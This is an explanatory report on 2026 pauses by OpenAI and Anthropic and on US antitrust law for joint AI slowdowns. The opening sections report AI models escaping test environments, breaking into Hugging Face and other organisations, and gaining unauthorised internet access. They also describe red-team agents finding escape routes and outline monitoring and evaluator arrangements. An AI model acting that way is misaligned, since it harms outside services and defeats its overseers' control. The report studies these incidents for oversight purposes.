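In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic held back over the following months.

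| Announced | What the company held back | Reason it gave | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: work on GPT-6 Astra that lacked stronger security | Astra's possible Critical rating | OpenAI judged Astra fit for release on 1 September |
| 18 August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
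| 31 August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and some training | Its models' break-ins during tests | Tests and most training had resumed |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' safety concerns | Unclear |
| 30 November | Anthropic: early training of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | A wish for stronger safeguards | Training due in January at the earliest |

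### Threshold, incident or pressure

OpenAI slowed Astra in August because of a written threshold. The model had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out a Critical rating. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, much as drug law does. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough. Members of Congress were calling for new restrictions, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, and this pressure may have made the rule easier to follow.

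The causes of the two-week training pause are harder to separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons. The incident probably mattered more, because OpenAI began restricting its research systems immediately afterwards, before it had the worrying results for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework.

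OpenAI also introduced a rule that makes it easier for its staff to be cautious. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) presents the company's August decisions as a response to cases in which its models had gained access to real computer systems. iXBT's *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) reports that some high-risk training environments stayed closed after most work had resumed. Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed.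 Anthropic therefore paused some work six months after dropping its pledge, but only after its models had broken into other organisations.

OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the company had AI agents try to escape from its research systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it restarted training. People can rarely tell whether a precaution prevented anything, but this pause uncovered flaws that had been unknown.

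KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. KTVU's short report mentions no written threshold and does not establish how much the summer's bad publicity influenced the decision. If the account is right, OpenAI acted on its employees' objections before a release, without a new break-in forcing it to.

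Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its latest delay was meant to hold the company to a higher standard, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By the company's account, no threshold or incident triggered it. Amodei announced the delay in an essay calling for an industry slowdown and new laws, so he may also have wanted to influence legislators and rivals.

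### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no sum. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security after the July incidents. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. These people could otherwise have worked on products or more capable models.

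Anthropic's November delay will last at least six weeks. Amodei called this substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind by about half. The company has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei described such delays as costly.

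Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company had gone public on 19 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts its value at around $1.3 trillion, down from $2 trillion on its first day of trading. One day's rise in such a volatile share price cannot show that investors liked the delay, but it is some evidence that the delay did not cause a large loss of value.

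The incidents themselves most clearly damaged OpenAI's standing. In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. A manager who wants to delay a launch can now cite the lawsuit as a penalty the company may face if it doesn't act on a risk.

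### A letter that employers signed too

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies called for the ability to deliberately slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signatories, along with Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders. Anthropic also endorsed the letter as a company.

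The 13 current and former employees who published "A Right to Warn" in 2024 were challenging their employers. An employee who signs a letter alongside her own chief executive risks much less. Signing together also lets each employee see that others share her concern, which the students in the smoke-filled room never found out. But the letter's broad support makes it weaker evidence of dissent, because a signer can support the ability to slow down without opposing any particular launch. We cannot tell from the evidence whether the letter influenced any of the later pauses.

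### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access during development matters. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

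Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. However, METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access, and some others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

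METR soon used its freedom to publish an awkward estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

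The rules on how evaluators talk to OpenAI staff could discourage a worried employee from coming forward. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The employee would therefore be identified to OpenAI before explaining the problem. A critic quoted in the same report said none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

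Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge, and he is right, judging by the published terms.

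### The White House accord and the case against slowing down

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its new programme supports its commitments under the accord. The accord makes it easier for each company to admit outsiders, because its main rivals have agreed to do the same. But it is not legally enforceable, so a company that admits evaluators on restrictive terms risks little beyond criticism.

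President Trump presented the accord without accepting the case for a slowdown. In *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), the Associated Press reports his promise not to hold the industry back. His administration had earlier defended its order against state AI laws partly as a way to keep pace with China. Amodei accepts some of this argument. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and says authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it if Chinese developers did not slow down. Several such delays in a row might use up most of it.

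Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can hold back a model when it finds a problem, and companies without that problem can continue.

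The events of 2026 partly support Zuckerberg, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work without a general agreement. But the completed training pauses lasted only days or weeks, and most followed incidents. None tested whether a company would wait six months while its rivals released better models. Amodei has suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it, and has asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers can agree on a common pace.

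## Antitrust law and agreements among AI companies to slow down

An AI company may pause its own training whenever it likes, but if it agrees with a rival that both will pause, the two may be breaking American antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can cooperate at their customers' expense. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for a partial waiver of that law. Most of the current and former antitrust officials who replied were sceptical that the industry needed one.

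### Why a developer might want company

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause training for three months, and pausing costs a developer 1 unit in delayed sales (all figures here are invented). Each pause also makes an accident less likely, which is worth 2 units to each developer, because an accident at either would bring lawsuits and new rules for both. If only one pauses, the other also takes customers worth 4 units from it.

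| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A continues | Neither gains or loses | A gains 6, B loses 3 |
| A pauses | A loses 3, B gains 6 | Each gains 3 |

A and B are each better off continuing, whatever the other does. Both continue and gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had paused. A binding agreement would solve their problem, much as the joint letter of 1974 did for biologists. But the biologists were not selling anything to the public, whereas the developers' customers would wait three months longer for better products and have no say in the agreement.

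### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

Courts judge whether an agreement is reasonable in two ways. Some agreements are automatically illegal ("per se" illegal) because they nearly always harm customers. Competitors who fix prices, divide up territories or agree to produce less usually cannot defend themselves by showing that the result was fair. Courts judge most other agreements by weighing their effects, under what is called the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show harm to competition. If the companies then show a benefit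 to competition, such as a better product, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

The choice between these methods often decides the case. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement, in which AI developers commit to slow capability growth so that safety work can catch up, as a plain agreement to restrict output. The firm doubts that any safety argument would then succeed.

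Companies can sometimes keep a restriction from being automatically illegal by showing that it supports a larger, lawful project. This is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which William Howard Taft set out as an appeals judge in 1898. A baker who sells her shop may promise the buyer not to open another one across the street, because few people would pay the full price without that promise. Two bakers who only agree to stay out of each other's streets can't use this defense, because their agreement supports no larger project. Under the same doctrine, two AI developers who set up a joint laboratory might agree that neither will release the model they are testing there until the tests are finished. The restriction has to be reasonably necessary to the project, so the laboratory would not justify an agreement to delay all their other models.

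### The engineers who refused to compete on price

The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding in its code of ethics. Members could not discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued, and the society replied that low bids would tempt engineers to skimp on their work and endanger the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against the society without deciding whether low bids were dangerous. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition. Congress had already decided that competition was good, so a defendant could not argue that competition was harmful in its market. He added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since sellers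 of almost anything can claim that price competition lowers quality.

The engineers' rule kept their fees up, which made their safety argument look self-serving, whereas AI developers who paused would be giving up sales, at least at first. That difference might not help the developers much, because the Court did not base its decision on the society's motives. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington who had jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. It held the boycott automatically illegal, even though higher fees might well have improved their clients' defence.

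The companies would do better to argue that some kinds of safety cooperation improve competition. Business customers want models that do not break into other people's computers, and a shared test could help them compare products. A court can weigh that benefit, but probably not the main benefit of a slowdown, which is a lower risk of disaster for people who may never have bought anything from an AI company. In the example above, a judge who followed the 1978 decision would count the customers' three-month wait against the pause but leave out most of its intended benefit.

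### The year 2000 bug

Congress has sometimes relaxed antitrust rules in response to a technical danger. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. In the late 1990s, banks and hospitals needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would keep working. The suppliers' lawyers had reason to advise against answering, because a customer could use an honest mistake against the company in court. Competitors who wanted to compare repairs also worried about antitrust law.

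The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which President Clinton signed in October 1998, addressed companies' worries about both liability and antitrust. It generally barred people from using a company's formal readiness disclosure in court to prove that its contents were true. A company was liable for an inaccurate statement about its readiness only if a plaintiff proved by clear and convincing evidence that it knew the statement was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about the truth. The Act also temporarily exempted companies from the antitrust laws when they worked together solely to correct or avoid year 2000 computer failures, or shared information for that purpose.

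The exemption was narrow. It ended in July 2001 and never covered boycotts, dividing markets, or agreements to fix prices or output. The Act also left companies liable for the failures themselves, although Congress restricted lawsuits over them in a separate law the next year. It is hard to know how much the Act changed what companies disclosed, because they also faced a deadline that nobody could postpone.

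An antitrust exemption for AI modeled on the 1998 Y2K exemption would let developers discuss faults and repairs, but its exclusion for agreements to limit output would probably rule out a joint delay in training. The Y2K bug also had a known cause. Companies could test for it by setting a machine's clock forward, and they could share repairs with competitors without reducing output.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. The US Commerce Department had estimated American spending on them at about $100 billion. The economist John Quiggin and other critics pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that these places relied less on old computers and could copy repairs that others had paid for. Some failures did cause harm, as in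 Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. The critics' comparison suggests that some of the money was wasted, but it cannot show how the large, old systems of banks and governments would have behaved without repair.

### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement on sharing information about hacking. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the agencies said that well-designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical information, such as an attack's signature or a way to block it, but not prices, output, customers or business plans.

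A statement like this is weaker than an exemption. It describes how the two agencies intend to use their discretion, and a judge may find it persuasive, but it does not stop a customer from suing. Only Congress can create a new exemption, so agencies cannot do it by interpreting the law generously.

### Amodei's request and the replies

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed embedded evaluators as a first step and coordination among developers in democratic countries as a second. He wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Holland & Knight point out that his second step could also include limits on computing power, on training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver for conversations would not cover those limits. Much of the dispute comes from people confusing a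 request to allow conversations with a request to allow agreements on limits.

OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg story, reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety.

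Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted barriers against newcomers. The worked example partly supports his suspicion. If A and B paused while a third developer kept going, they would lose customers to it, so they have good reason to want rules that bind everyone else. Smaller technology companies have raised similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

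Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, was more welcoming. He thought existing law left room for safety work, said the government was considering an update to the 2014 guidance, and offered a meeting to any developer that asked. On 17 September he said none had asked. By 7 October AI companies were seeking much more than a waiver for conversations. They had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

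Two officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who had chaired the FTC, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies did not have to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law did not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Kanter is right about exchanging technical warnings, but his answer does not help a developer that thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. Khan's answer depends partly on laws that punish a company after its product has hurt someone, which is late if the harm is very large.

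David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the harshest attack. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," he told Amodei and Altman in a post quoted at length in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), a conservative commentary in Townhall. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He also said they had commercial reasons to do so, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits, and customers dislike unpredictable models.

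Each company is free to slow down alone, as Sacks says, and both have done so for short periods. But a duopoly makes it harder for either to wait, since each knows who will take its customers. Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If the two companies took that advice literally, their agreement might violate the Sherman Act.

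Other critics object to the exemption but would allow supervised talks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and many of them wanted guidance from the agencies. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said the 1978 engineers' decision arguably barred any weighing of safety against competition. If so, guidance would not be enough to protect a joint pause.

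### A lawsuit from subscribers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of the companies argued for government help by describing the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

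The suit has weaknesses. Executives who praise an essay on social media have not necessarily agreed to anything, and under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs need more than evidence that companies behaved alike. They must also show that the agreement hurt them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. AI subscribers may have similar trouble proving what a faster model would have done for them.

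Even a weak suit makes a company's lawyers more cautious, because the possible damages are large. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal three-month pause made the service worth 10% less to them. Their loss would be $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. California's fine for a developer that violates its own safety plan is at most $1 million per violation. On these figures, pausing with a rival could cost a company far more than violating its safety plan, although the violation might also lead to other lawsuits.

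### Three agreements

Of three possible agreements among AI developers, sharing threat data carries the least antitrust risk. Suppose a developer discovers prompts that get past its filters on biological weapons, and warns its rivals. That warning would closely resemble what the 2014 statement approved, provided it did not include release dates or business plans. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly already working together in April 2026 against Chinese copying of their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the antitrust division, declined to comment specifically on that arrangement but said his staff monitored such cooperation. The developers would take on more risk if they also agreed to refuse service to a particular customer, because a court could call that a boycott.

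A shared safety test is also likely to be legal, and a court would probably weigh its effects. But the companies could design a test that their own models pass and a newcomer's models fail. Something similar happened with the boiler code when a vice-president of a company that made safety cut-offs for boilers sat on one of ASME's committees. He helped draft an official reply that cast doubt on a rival's device, and his company's salesmen used it to discourage the rival's customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable. AI developers could reduce this risk by having an independent body write the test and opening it to everyone.

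AI developers could also register their joint work under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will weigh the effects of qualifying research ventures and standards work. Registration limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. If developers agree on a shared test but each decides for itself what to do when a model fails, the test restricts nobody. A promise by all of them never to release a failing model would be more legally doubtful, and they would have to argue that customers could not trust the test without that promise.

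The companies would most need a waiver for the third agreement, to delay training for three months. Developers sell access to models, and they would be jointly postponing better ones. A court might find the agreement automatically illegal. If the court weighed the effects instead, the 1978 decision would probably prevent it from considering the companies' best argument. The companies could try to attach the delay to a joint project, such as building a shared monitoring system that all of them needed before training could safely restart. The court would then ask why each company could not restart on its own once it had installed the system.

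Companies may still jointly ask Congress to impose the same delay by law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when competitors lobby for rules that would benefit them. A statute requiring every large developer to stop for three months would bind companies that had refused to join a private agreement, and elected politicians would be accountable for it.

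### Carmakers who agreed not to compete on clean exhaust

A slowdown agreement could also make products less safe. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a cartel on diesel emissions. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and agreed, in effect, not to compete by using it.

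The Commission had never before treated an agreement that limited only technical development as a cartel. It also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was lawful, including their work on a standard shape for the tank's filler opening.

An agreement among AI developers could have the same defect. Suppose they all promise to test each new model for exactly 30 days. A company that would have tested for 60 days and advertised it now has an excuse to stop early, and its customers cannot choose the more careful product. A waiver should therefore cover only minimum precautions and leave every company free to do more. The EU's antitrust chief argued in September 2026 that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model that deletes their files, but customers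 have much less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

### Congress and the agencies by December 2026

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed adding an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, which legislators regard as a bill they must pass. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push for the bill to also limit sales of advanced chips to China. Congress was still negotiating the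 final text on 1 December, so developers could not yet rely on an exemption.

The Justice Department and the FTC were also revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). On 3 December the Justice Department published separate guidance on AI, which prosecutors will use to evaluate companies' compliance programmes (US Department of Justice (2026), *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance*). The guidance creates no new duties. Prosecutors may give a company credit for a serious programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct, and for finding and reporting a problem itself (Smalley (2026), *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). This may help a company that takes precautions alone, but whether competitors may agree to pause together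 is a separate legal question.

The White House met the six companies that had signed its accord on the same day. They agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These promises carry little antitrust risk because they do not limit what anyone may build or when. If the same companies agreed at such a meeting to delay training, the presence of officials would not make the agreement legal. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld oil companies' price-fixing convictions, although the companies said government officials had known of their scheme and approved it.

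State attorneys general can also bring antitrust cases, and a favorable letter from the federal government does not bind them. Democrats took five of these offices from Republicans in the November 2026 elections, and thirteen states will have a new attorney general in January 2027. Many of the new attorneys general campaigned on stronger antitrust enforcement, according to Foley & Lardner's *Why State AGs Belong On Every Antitrust Risk Checklist* (2026).
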